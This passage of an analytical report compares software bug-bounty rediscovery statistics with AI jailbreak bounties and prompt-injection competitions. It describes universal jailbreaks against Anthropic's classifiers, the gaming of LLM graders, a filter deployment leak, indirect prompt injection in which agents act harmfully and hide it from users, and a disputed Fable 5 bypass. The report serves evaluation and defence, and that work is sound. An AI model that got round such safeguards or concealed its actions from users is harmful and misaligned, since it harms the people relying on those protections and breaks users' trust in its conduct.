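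The early cluster could have other causes. Researchers might save up flaws from development releases to report them for a higher reward in stable ones, but the paper found no evidence of such a premium in either program's reward policies. The paper also suggests, without testing the idea, that flaws may be easiest to find soon after developers introduce them. A new tool or published technique could also lead several people to the same flaw in the same week.

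If the 8.63% chance of discovery in 81 days stayed constant, a flaw of the same difficulty would have even odds of being found within about 20 months. But the chance falls after the first days, so flaws not found by then will typically take longer.

Rediscovery also depends on where people choose to look. Critical flaws in Firefox had a higher rediscovery rate than moderate or low ones, even though developers patched them in 24 days on average, compared with 133 days for moderate flaws and 183 for low ones. Atefi and colleagues think the rate was higher partly because rewards rise with severity. In Chromium, critical flaws again had the highest rate, but low-severity flaws had a higher rate than high and moderate ones, perhaps because they are easier to find. In figures that the platform Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was lower for the most severe of five levels (16.9%)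 than for the second (28.1%) or third (25.8%). A low rate for one kind of flaw can therefore mean that it is hard to find, or that few people are looking for it.

### Bounty finds and exploited flaws

Atefi and colleagues also compared what outsiders and internal teams find. Outsiders submitted 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox reports. In Chromium, internal teams most often reported reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for some data (32.5%), while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. In Firefox, both groups reported memory-boundary errors most often, but internal teams found most in the part that compiles JavaScript as it runs, and outsiders in the part that represents the content of web pages.

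For both browsers, the two groups' reports differed significantly in release type, severity, kind of weakness, component and programming language. With thousands of reports, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The differences also partly reflect where each group worked, since 79% of external Chromium reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. The other four differences remained among reports on stable releases alone, which is reasonable evidence that outsiders add something to the internal team's work. These differences also mean that a capture-recapture estimate that uses insiders and outsiders as its two groups could be too high, as in the example with different skills.

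Attackers' finds matter most. The researchers identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. They started from a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and added flaws whose tracker comments contained phrases such as "exploited in the wild".

| | Exploited flaws | External reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium: affects stable releases | 100% | 78.9% |
| Chromium: high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
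| Firefox: affects stable releases | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| Firefox: critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

The differences in release type and severity are statistically significant for both browsers. The kinds of weakness look more alike. Memory-boundary errors were the most common weakness among exploited flaws in both browsers, and among external reports they ranked first in Firefox and a close second in Chromium. The clearest mismatch was in XPConnect, a Firefox component that was the most common location of exploited flaws but relatively rare in external reports. Too many categories were empty to test whether exploited flaws and external reports differed in weakness type or component. With so few exploited flaws, the results may not generalise.

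They conclude that programs should steer researchers towards the kinds of flaws that attackers use. But the differences in release type and severity may reflect what attackers choose to use more than what they can find. An attacker gains little from a minor flaw, or from one in a version that few people run. The comparison also covers only detected attacks.

A bounty crowd is therefore a plausible stand-in for attackers in the broad kinds of weakness it finds, but a poor one in where it looks. Someone using the record this way should focus on severe flaws in the released product and look for components that have been attacked but where researchers report few flaws. Even then, finding similar types of flaw does not show that researchers and attackers find the same flaws. A direct measure would be the share of exploited flaws that a researcher had independently reported, which Atefi and colleagues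 do not give.

### Other estimates of rediscovery

Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one person for a flaw. He contacted the finders or checked their public reports to confirm that they had worked independently. In 2017 the research organisation RAND published Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which used a private group's collection of exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Ablon and Bogart measured how often other people found and disclosed the same flaws.

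| Flaws | Number | Share rediscovered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | 182 | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Chrome, high and critical, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 1,798 | 10.8% | Until the patch |
| Android, high and critical, 2015–2016 (Herr and colleagues) | 352 | 21.9% | Until the patch |
| Firefox, high and critical, 2012–2016 (Herr and colleagues) | 472 | 14.0% | Until the patch |
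| OpenSSL, medium and above, 2014–2016 (Herr and colleagues) | 57 | 3.5% | Until the patch |
| Private exploits, 2002–2016 (Ablon and Bogart) | 207 | 0.87% | 90 days |
| The same exploits | 207 | 5.7% | One year |
| The same exploits | 207 | 40% | 14 years |

Rediscovery rates for publicly reported flaws vary a lot, even for one product. Finifter and colleagues had earlier calculated 4.6% for Chrome, less than half of Herr and colleagues' figure. One reason to expect such differences is that a slower repair gives other people more time to find the flaw. Ozment says that Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, but half of his 14 rediscovered flaws had waited at least 128 days for one.

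The gap between public and private flaws is much larger. After three months, other people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with the 0.87% that CyberScoop reports for the private exploits after 90 days. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the studies' different data and questions. They counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, while RAND counted matches between a private collection and public disclosures. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND's method misses flaws that other governments or criminals have found and kept secret, so the true rate must be at least as high as RAND's and could be much higher.

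Selection probably also explains some of the gap. Researchers are likely to report an easy flaw before anyone can keep it secret for long, so a private collection will contain a large share of hard ones. Threatpost reports that about a quarter of such flaws go undiscovered by others for an average of 9.5 years. The flaws that a bounty crowd has missed are also harder, on average, than the ones it has found. Private exploits may therefore be a better guide than the duplicates in a bounty record to when others will find the missed flaws, although these exploits are not a random sample of undiscovered flaws either.

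### Whether a low rate makes flaw-hunting pointless

If outsiders rarely rediscover a flaw, attackers may rarely find it either, and reporting it could do more harm than good. Rescorla makes this argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* by comparing two kinds of harm. When a flaw and its patch become public, attackers learn of the flaw and break into systems whose owners are slow to install the patch. The harm from these intrusions is C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, secret attacks before it becomes public cause additional harm, C_priv.

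Someone who discovers a flaw and discloses it causes C_pub for certain. Someone who keeps quiet causes no intrusions unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost of intrusions only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

At a rediscovery rate of 9%, secret attacks would have to do about ten times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla thinks secret attacks usually do less damage, because only a few attackers know of the flaw and someone is likely to notice if it is used widely.

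To estimate p, he assumed that every flaw in a product is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance of rediscovery is then low if the pool of flaws is large compared with the number people find. He examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database and found only weak signs that the pool was shrinking. Under his most favourable assumptions, finding half of the flaws would take about two and a half years. If the pool is not shrinking, p is close to zero.

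He also considered the case in which someone eventually finds every flaw. Even then, disclosing a flaw now brings forward a cost that would otherwise come later. At an annual discount rate of 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would be at least 12% more costly than disclosure by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it would have to be at least 52% more costly. He concluded that the evidence does not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort spent on finding flaws, and suggested moving some of that effort to faster patching and recovery from attacks.

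Ozment replied that rediscovery is too common to ignore. His 7.7% rediscovery rate is probably an undercount, since it covers only the months before a patch and only the cases Microsoft credited. The decline that he and Schechter later found in OpenBSD's old code is also evidence that the pool of vulnerabilities shrinks.

A more basic problem is the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. When difficulty varies, the flaws that people have just found tend to be the easy ones, so they are more likely to be found again than the average flaw is to be found. In the system with 10 easy and 100 hard flaws, a group of fifty has an average chance of 11% of finding a given flaw, but the chance is 73% if another group of fifty has already found it. Reported flaws can therefore be rediscovered often even when the pool is large and barely shrinking. Rescorla acknowledges that people rediscover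 some obvious flaws, but he expects the chance to be small or zero for most.

The measured rates don't settle the matter, because even Android's 21.9% would satisfy the inequality only if secret attacks cost more than three and a half times as much as public ones. The rates are also based mostly on people who reported the flaw, whereas the argument is about attackers. But they cover only the time before a patch. A flaw that nobody repairs stays open for years, and 40% of the private exploits in RAND's study eventually became public through someone else's work.

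The damage caused by disclosure matters as much as the rate of rediscovery. If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when p is above 67%. If automatic updates cut the public damage by 90%, the threshold falls to 17%. Rescorla himself says that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive, and that the calculation changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. A website's operator can often do that by changing the code on its own servers. The public damage, C_pub, is then close to zero, and almost any chance of rediscovery by an attacker justifies the repair, though not necessarily the cost of the search that found the flaw.

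## Reading the results of public jailbreak bounties

A software bounty pays for each separate flaw, so its record is a list of finds. AI developers' jailbreak bounties mostly pay for a universal jailbreak, which is rare, and the headline result is often just whether anyone found one. To judge a model by that result, a reader needs to know how the developer defined "universal" and which version of the safeguards people attacked.

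### Definitions of a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information. The paper is concerned with a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that only occasionally works on a single question is of limited use.

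To define a winning jailbreak, the developer running a bounty has to choose a list of forbidden questions, how good an answer must be, and how many of the questions one jailbreak must get the model to answer. In its first program of this kind, Anthropic required answers to all ten questions on its list, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. OpenAI asks for a single prompt that gets every question on its list answered from a fresh chat.

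Even one developer's definition can change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from Anthropic, cites the definition by Sharma and colleagues but words it as success on "a majority" of the questions. That is a much lower threshold than the vast majority, and the first program's results look quite different under it.

### Anthropic's invited program

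In 2024, Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty on its released models and announced another for safeguards it had not yet deployed. These were Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check user messages and model outputs and block any that look harmful. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

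Anthropic used HackerOne to invite 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of these as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. This count is more useful than the Pentagon pilot's 1,400 registrations because it excludes people who never started.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, puts the effort at more than 3,000 hours over two months, close to the bottom of the paper's range. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each participant was active, and calibrated the total against surveys of participants' self-reported hours. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the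 self-reports may make the estimate too high.

None of the researchers' 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail, so Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It still paid out $95,000 because the reward for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. The total includes almost $3,000 for survey responses.

Nine of the reports contained answers to more than six questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. All nine would count as universal jailbreaks under the "majority" wording. If answers must be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful researcher got answers to six across all of their reports.

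The crowd as a whole did better than any one member. At half detail, four of the 113 reports contained an answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Together, the reports contained answers to all ten questions, although no single jailbreak produced them all.

One further report at first seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues left it out of the result because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an ordinary software bounty would have accepted the report, and a user of the deployed system would have received the text regardless of which part had failed.

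The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because Anthropic had set the filters to favour robustness over usability. No company could sell a chatbot that refuses so many requests, so the program tested whether people could break a system much stricter than any the public would use.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. The contest had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

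Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort, or roughly 11 hours per participant. Its chart of the levels also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who tried without passing it, just as the HackerOne payment data leave out researchers who never earned a bounty.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called a second borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but in ways that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more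 than it had promised.

The successes may have come late because the prizes attracted better researchers or persuaded people to keep going. They may also have come late because a jailbreak for eight questions takes days to develop. One week of results isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why the two results do not form one curve

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the first 3,000 hours and one in the next 3,700. Anthropic changed almost everything between the two tests, so these results don't form a single discovery curve.

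| | Invited program | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Ordinary requests refused | About 44% | Probably far fewer |
| Admission | 405 people by invitation | Open to the public |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
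| Feedback on answers | One retry after learning which answers passed | Automatic grading during the contest |
| Top reward | $15,000 per report | $20,000, first finder only |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

The change in the classifiers matters most. After the invited program, Anthropic built improved classifiers from a smaller model, with more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested them on chemical weapons, which was also the subject of the demonstration, so the public probably attacked this version or a similar one.

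The improved filters were not necessarily easier to break. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the invited program, filters built with the new method let fewer attacks through than the prototype had. But those prompts came from people who had been attacking the prototype, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not be fully representative.

Participants also had an advantage over real attackers because they could have an answer graded and then adjust their approach. A real attacker could check a set of instructions only by trying to follow them. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged for the whole week. It says that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filters and fix a weakness once it finds one.

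Even if none of this had changed, finding zero universal jailbreaks in one program and one in the other would be too close to show a difference. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a crowd that searched for 4,720 hours would have a 28% chance of finding none. Counting the borderline case as a second success lowers that chance to 8%. The larger contrast, between no winners in the invited program and four in the demonstration, comes from comparing a single report in the former with all of a person's attempts in the latter.

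### Later campaigns on HackerOne

In spring 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to test an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). The program ran until 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4, then its latest model.

Cunningham and colleagues give results for four generations of the filters. They don't name the campaigns, but the oldest system in their comparison guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures for that system probably include the spring program. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get answers to at least six of eight questions at half detail or better.

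| Filters | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Answered all eight at half detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | Not stated |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

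The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage version saves money because a cheap filter screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better filter. In the production system, the first stage is a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute.

Researchers found five universal jailbreaks in the first two systems, judged by the standard of the original invited program. The four in the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, by their finders' own account, and the one in the exchange classifier took 100. These times show that a capable person could break the oldest filters in less than a working week. They include only people who succeeded, so they don't show how many others spent a week and found nothing.

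The two-stage result is weaker than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues say that no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This test is stricter than the half-detail test they apply to the other systems, so some of the five high-risk vulnerabilities may have yielded answers to all eight at half detail. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

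The researchers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. One of them found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and no one got answers to all eight questions at half detail. This was the best result of the four systems, but the counts are small. If the production system had been as easy to break per query as the oldest one, it would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems together, which received 59% of the queries but had 8 of the 21 vulnerabilities. If all four systems had been equally easy to break per query and the finds were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur only about 4% of the time.

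Changes in the bounty's terms may explain part of the improvement. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The high-risk count includes attacks that answer six or seven of the eight questions, and the lower rewards gave researchers less reason to develop or submit those attacks. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice.

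The number of queries is also an uncertain measure of effort. Researchers sent about 114 queries an hour to the production system, which suggests that at least some of them used scripts. Someone who tries thousands of small variations adds far more to the total than someone who spends an afternoon on one careful attempt. Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users whose requests the filters refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

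Anthropic has since made the bounty permanent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Applicants can join at any time, and accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the current filters. The program description doesn't include the number of participants, reports or payments.

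### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of similar contests since 2025, each tied to particular models.

| Model | Testing period | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | From July 2026, no end date | Not stated | $50,000 |

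The first contest covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI kept both prizes for GPT-5 and added a rule that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applications were open for three weeks before testing began.

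OpenAI's one-prompt rule excludes jailbreaks that Anthropic's program could reward. Some researchers who attacked Anthropic's prototype worked gradually, over several turns. Someone who extracted all ten answers that way would not qualify for OpenAI's main prize, even though the harmful information would be the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions. The rewards no longer include the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, so partial success can earn only smaller awards, at OpenAI's discretion. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reports that the contest covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The testing dates come from VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

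In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It runs this program alongside a broader Safety Bug Bounty and a Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people had tested GPT-5.5 or whether any had succeeded. It might have raised the reward because nobody had won the lower one, but it could just as well have been more concerned about newer models or competing for skilled researchers.

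The terms of these contests alone give little evidence of how hard OpenAI's models are to jailbreak. They show what the company was willing to pay, and that it chose to admit vetted specialists instead of opening the contest to everyone.

### Partial successes

When Anthropic published its first results, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. By that standard, the invited program found many gaps, since nine reports unlocked at least seven of the ten questions.

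Sharma and colleagues reply with a simple model of a scientific process in which several steps must all succeed. Based on their most successful researcher's results, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers help, the attacker completes a three-step process 22% of the time and a ten-step process 0.6% of the time. Partial jailbreaks would then be a considerable concern for short processes but a small one for long processes.

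The model is meant only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who fails at one step can try a different jailbreak or look for the missing information elsewhere. The steps also differ in difficulty, as the range from four successful reports to more than 30 shows. An attacker who already knows nine steps and needs help with one only has to find a jailbreak for that one question.

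Whether a partial success matters depends on how well the questions match what an attacker would have to ask. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that malicious users would need answered. Outsiders can't check whether a developer has done this, because the questions in the current programs are confidential.

The number of questions also changes the result. In Anthropic's public demonstration, six people passed the seventh question and four of them passed the eighth, so a contest with seven questions would have had six winners.

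### How the answers are graded

In the invited program, language models graded researchers' answers. The models first produced their own answers to each question without safeguards and used these to list the key facts. They then awarded points for each key fact in a researcher's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the answers produced without safeguards.

Researchers soon found weaknesses in this grading method. Very long answers could score points by mentioning many technical details, and a milder version of a question could produce an answer that overlapped with the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the successful participants mostly exploited the grading rather than defeating the filters. They believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. If so, nine near misses is an overestimate.

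That conclusion also makes the null result harder to interpret. Participants had limited time and were paid for points, so they had reason to earn them by fooling the grader. If the grader had been harder to fool, they would have spent some of that time attacking the filters. According to the paper, participants also received their reward once an answer had half the detail and had no reason to go further, so stronger attacks may have been possible. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers with at least three-quarters of the detail.

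Graders can also reject answers that should pass. During the public demonstration, the automatic grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome in a second run. Most affected users submitted again. Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had stopped at the last question, and the number of winners remained four.

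A list of key facts is a poor test of whether the instructions as a whole are correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two attacks of a kind that had worked on the oldest filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An amateur who relied on the second attack would get wrong answers about two times in three and might not notice. Cunningham and colleagues were also worried by the gap between the two scores, which suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

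### Refusals of harmless requests

A filter that blocks every request cannot be jailbroken, so a bounty result means little without the share of harmless requests the system refused. That share fell from about 44% for Anthropic's prototype to between 0.04% and 0.07% for the four later systems, measured on real traffic. Researchers found five universal jailbreaks at half detail in the later systems and none in the prototype. The lower refusal rate could explain the difference, but the later researchers also had more experience and were offered higher rewards.

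Developers can also tighten the filters after a bounty has ended. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with cyberattack filters deliberately set to block many harmless requests too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a further tightening three weeks later. The new filter stops one bypass in more than 99% of cases, but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Any bounty result for the June version would therefore describe a system that has since been replaced.

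### Disputes over what is a jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to this change. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Once the US government learned of this, it restricted foreign access to the model, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality.

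Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as minor and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a founder of early bug bounty programs who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, went further. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she considers the behaviour standard defensive work and denies that any jailbreak took place. Unlike Anthropic, she had no stake in the model that would give her an obvious interest in playing down the finding.

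A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would not have recorded this bypass, yet it was serious enough for a government to act on. Around the same time, Anthropic rejected another researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

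To settle such cases more consistently, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could obtain it

A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Universality is only one of the four properties, so a narrow jailbreak can still rate as serious if it gives experts a capability they lacked. A jailbreak can also become less severe as public tools gain the same capabilities. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. If Anthropic publishes the ratings, the record would be much more like a software bounty's,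 with many finds of different severity.

### What the developers leave unpublished

Participants in Anthropic's standing program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even a fixed one), the questions, the details of the filters, the models they tested or other participants' names. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

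Developers have good reason to keep working jailbreaks and weapons questions secret, but less reason to withhold simple counts. A developer could publish the number of active participants, the hours they spent and the dates of successful reports without helping an attacker, and Anthropic published much of this for its first two tests.

The most important omission is how often two people find the same jailbreak. Anthropic presumably knows this number, because its standing program pays only for novel jailbreaks and so must check each report against earlier ones. The main results of Sharma and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues do not include it. Without it, outsiders can't use the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities found in the oldest system to estimate how many others the crowd missed.

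## Checking whether software bounty patterns hold for AI models

AI developers publish too little about their own bounties for outsiders to check whether most of the software patterns hold there. Organisers of open attack competitions publish more. They invite anyone to attack a set of AI models for prize money and count every attempt, including the failures that software bounties never record.

Most of these competitions test AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. Participants either talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in something it will read, such as a web page (indirect prompt injection). They usually win by getting the agent to take a forbidden action. The developers' jailbreak bounties look for detailed answers about weapons instead, so the competition results apply to them only loosely.

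### What the competitions counted

An early competition, HackAPrompt, attracted about 2,800 people from more than 50 countries. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), they wrote 600,000 prompts for ten challenges. The three models they attacked are long obsolete, so HackAPrompt is now mainly evidence that many people are willing to take part.

The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger competition in March and April 2025, sponsored mainly by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, and every model failed at least once in every scenario (Zou, Lin and colleagues, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). The models had code names, so participants did not know which one they were attacking. The success rate ranged from 1.47% of attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% on Llama 3.3 70B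 (Gray Swan, 2025).

Gray Swan followed this in late 2025 with a competition on indirect prompt injection. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports larger differences between models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more vulnerable models had not attracted more participants, so the differences probably reflect the models themselves.

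A third set of figures comes from a promotional press release for Stormrae (2026), a company that charges people to attack an AI agent that controls a pot of cryptocurrency. The figures are unverified.

| | Agent competition, 2025 | Injection competition, 2025 | Stormrae, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 14,959 |
| Models or agents attacked | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 | 64,526 |
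| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 | 5 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 | Over $28,000 |
| Attempts per participant | 900 | 585 | 4.3 |
| Successes per 1,000 attempts | 35 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Successes per participant | 31 | 19 | 0.0003 |

Stormrae had by far the largest crowd and the fewest attempts, perhaps because its participants had to buy credits. On average, participants in the agent competition each made about 200 times as many attempts as those in Stormrae's. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of search effort, even when the organiser counts everyone.

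The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the injection competition, participants entered only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of entries. A similar difference might explain why Zou and colleagues' breakdown by category gives an overall rate of 12.7% for the agent competition, although the totals imply about 3.5%.

### How many distinct jailbreaks

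The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how many distinct flaws a model has. Suppose model A has one flaw, which participants exploit in 500 of 10,000 attempts. Model B has 50 flaws, and participants exploit each of them twice in 10,000 attempts. The success rate is 5% against model A and 1% against model B, even though model B has 50 times as many flaws.

The 62,137 successes in the agent competition cover at most 968 combinations of model and scenario, an average of at least 64 for each. The successes within a combination could all be versions of one idea, or each could use a different idea.

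In software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if a single repair resolves both. Jailbreaks have no equally clear test, because developers often respond by retraining a model or a filter, which affects many attacks at once. Researchers group attacks by similarity instead, and the total depends heavily on how they do it. The successes in the injection competition could represent:

| What counts as one flaw | Number |
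|---|---|
| Each successful attempt | 8,648 |
| Each combination of model and scenario | At most 533 |
| Each general strategy | 27 |

Dziemian and colleagues got the 27 strategies by first having a language model label the attacks, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They reduced these to nearly 1,000 clusters and then to the final list, partly by hand, but another team could reasonably have stopped at 100 strategies.

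They also grouped successful attacks by similarity. Software converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.9 for the agent competition, so the two papers' groups are not directly comparable. In a competition that the cloud company Lambda ran with UC Berkeley, many of the 1,433 winning attacks also used the same approach in unrelated applications, according to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*.

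An estimate of unseen flaws can change greatly depending on how jailbreaks are grouped. Suppose a competition produces 200 successful jailbreaks. If they are grouped by exact wording, 190 are unique and the other ten form five identical pairs, so Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 190²/(2 × 5), or 3,610 unseen jailbreaks. If the same 200 are grouped into 20 strategies with ten successes each, the formula gives zero unseen strategies. The software estimators are likely to be too pessimistic when applied to wordings, since most of the unseen jailbreaks would be trivial variations. They are too optimistic for broad strategies, because a new version of an old strategy can still get past a defence that stops the other versions.

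Prizes also affect the count. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Participants could take over the prize by finding a shorter one, so they had a reason to keep rewriting attacks that already worked.

Some attacks counted as successes are not real failures of the model. Zou and colleagues found entries that passed the automated judges without meeting the intended criteria, and they used a stricter judge when choosing attacks for later tests. The paper gives examples of these false positives but no estimate of how common they were.

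### More attempts and more searchers

In the injection competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Böhme and Falk found diminishing returns with fuzzers, but they counted distinct flaws, whereas a participant with a working attack can add successes by reusing it without finding another flaw. The curves for several models became steeper after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants found an effective strategy and reused it.

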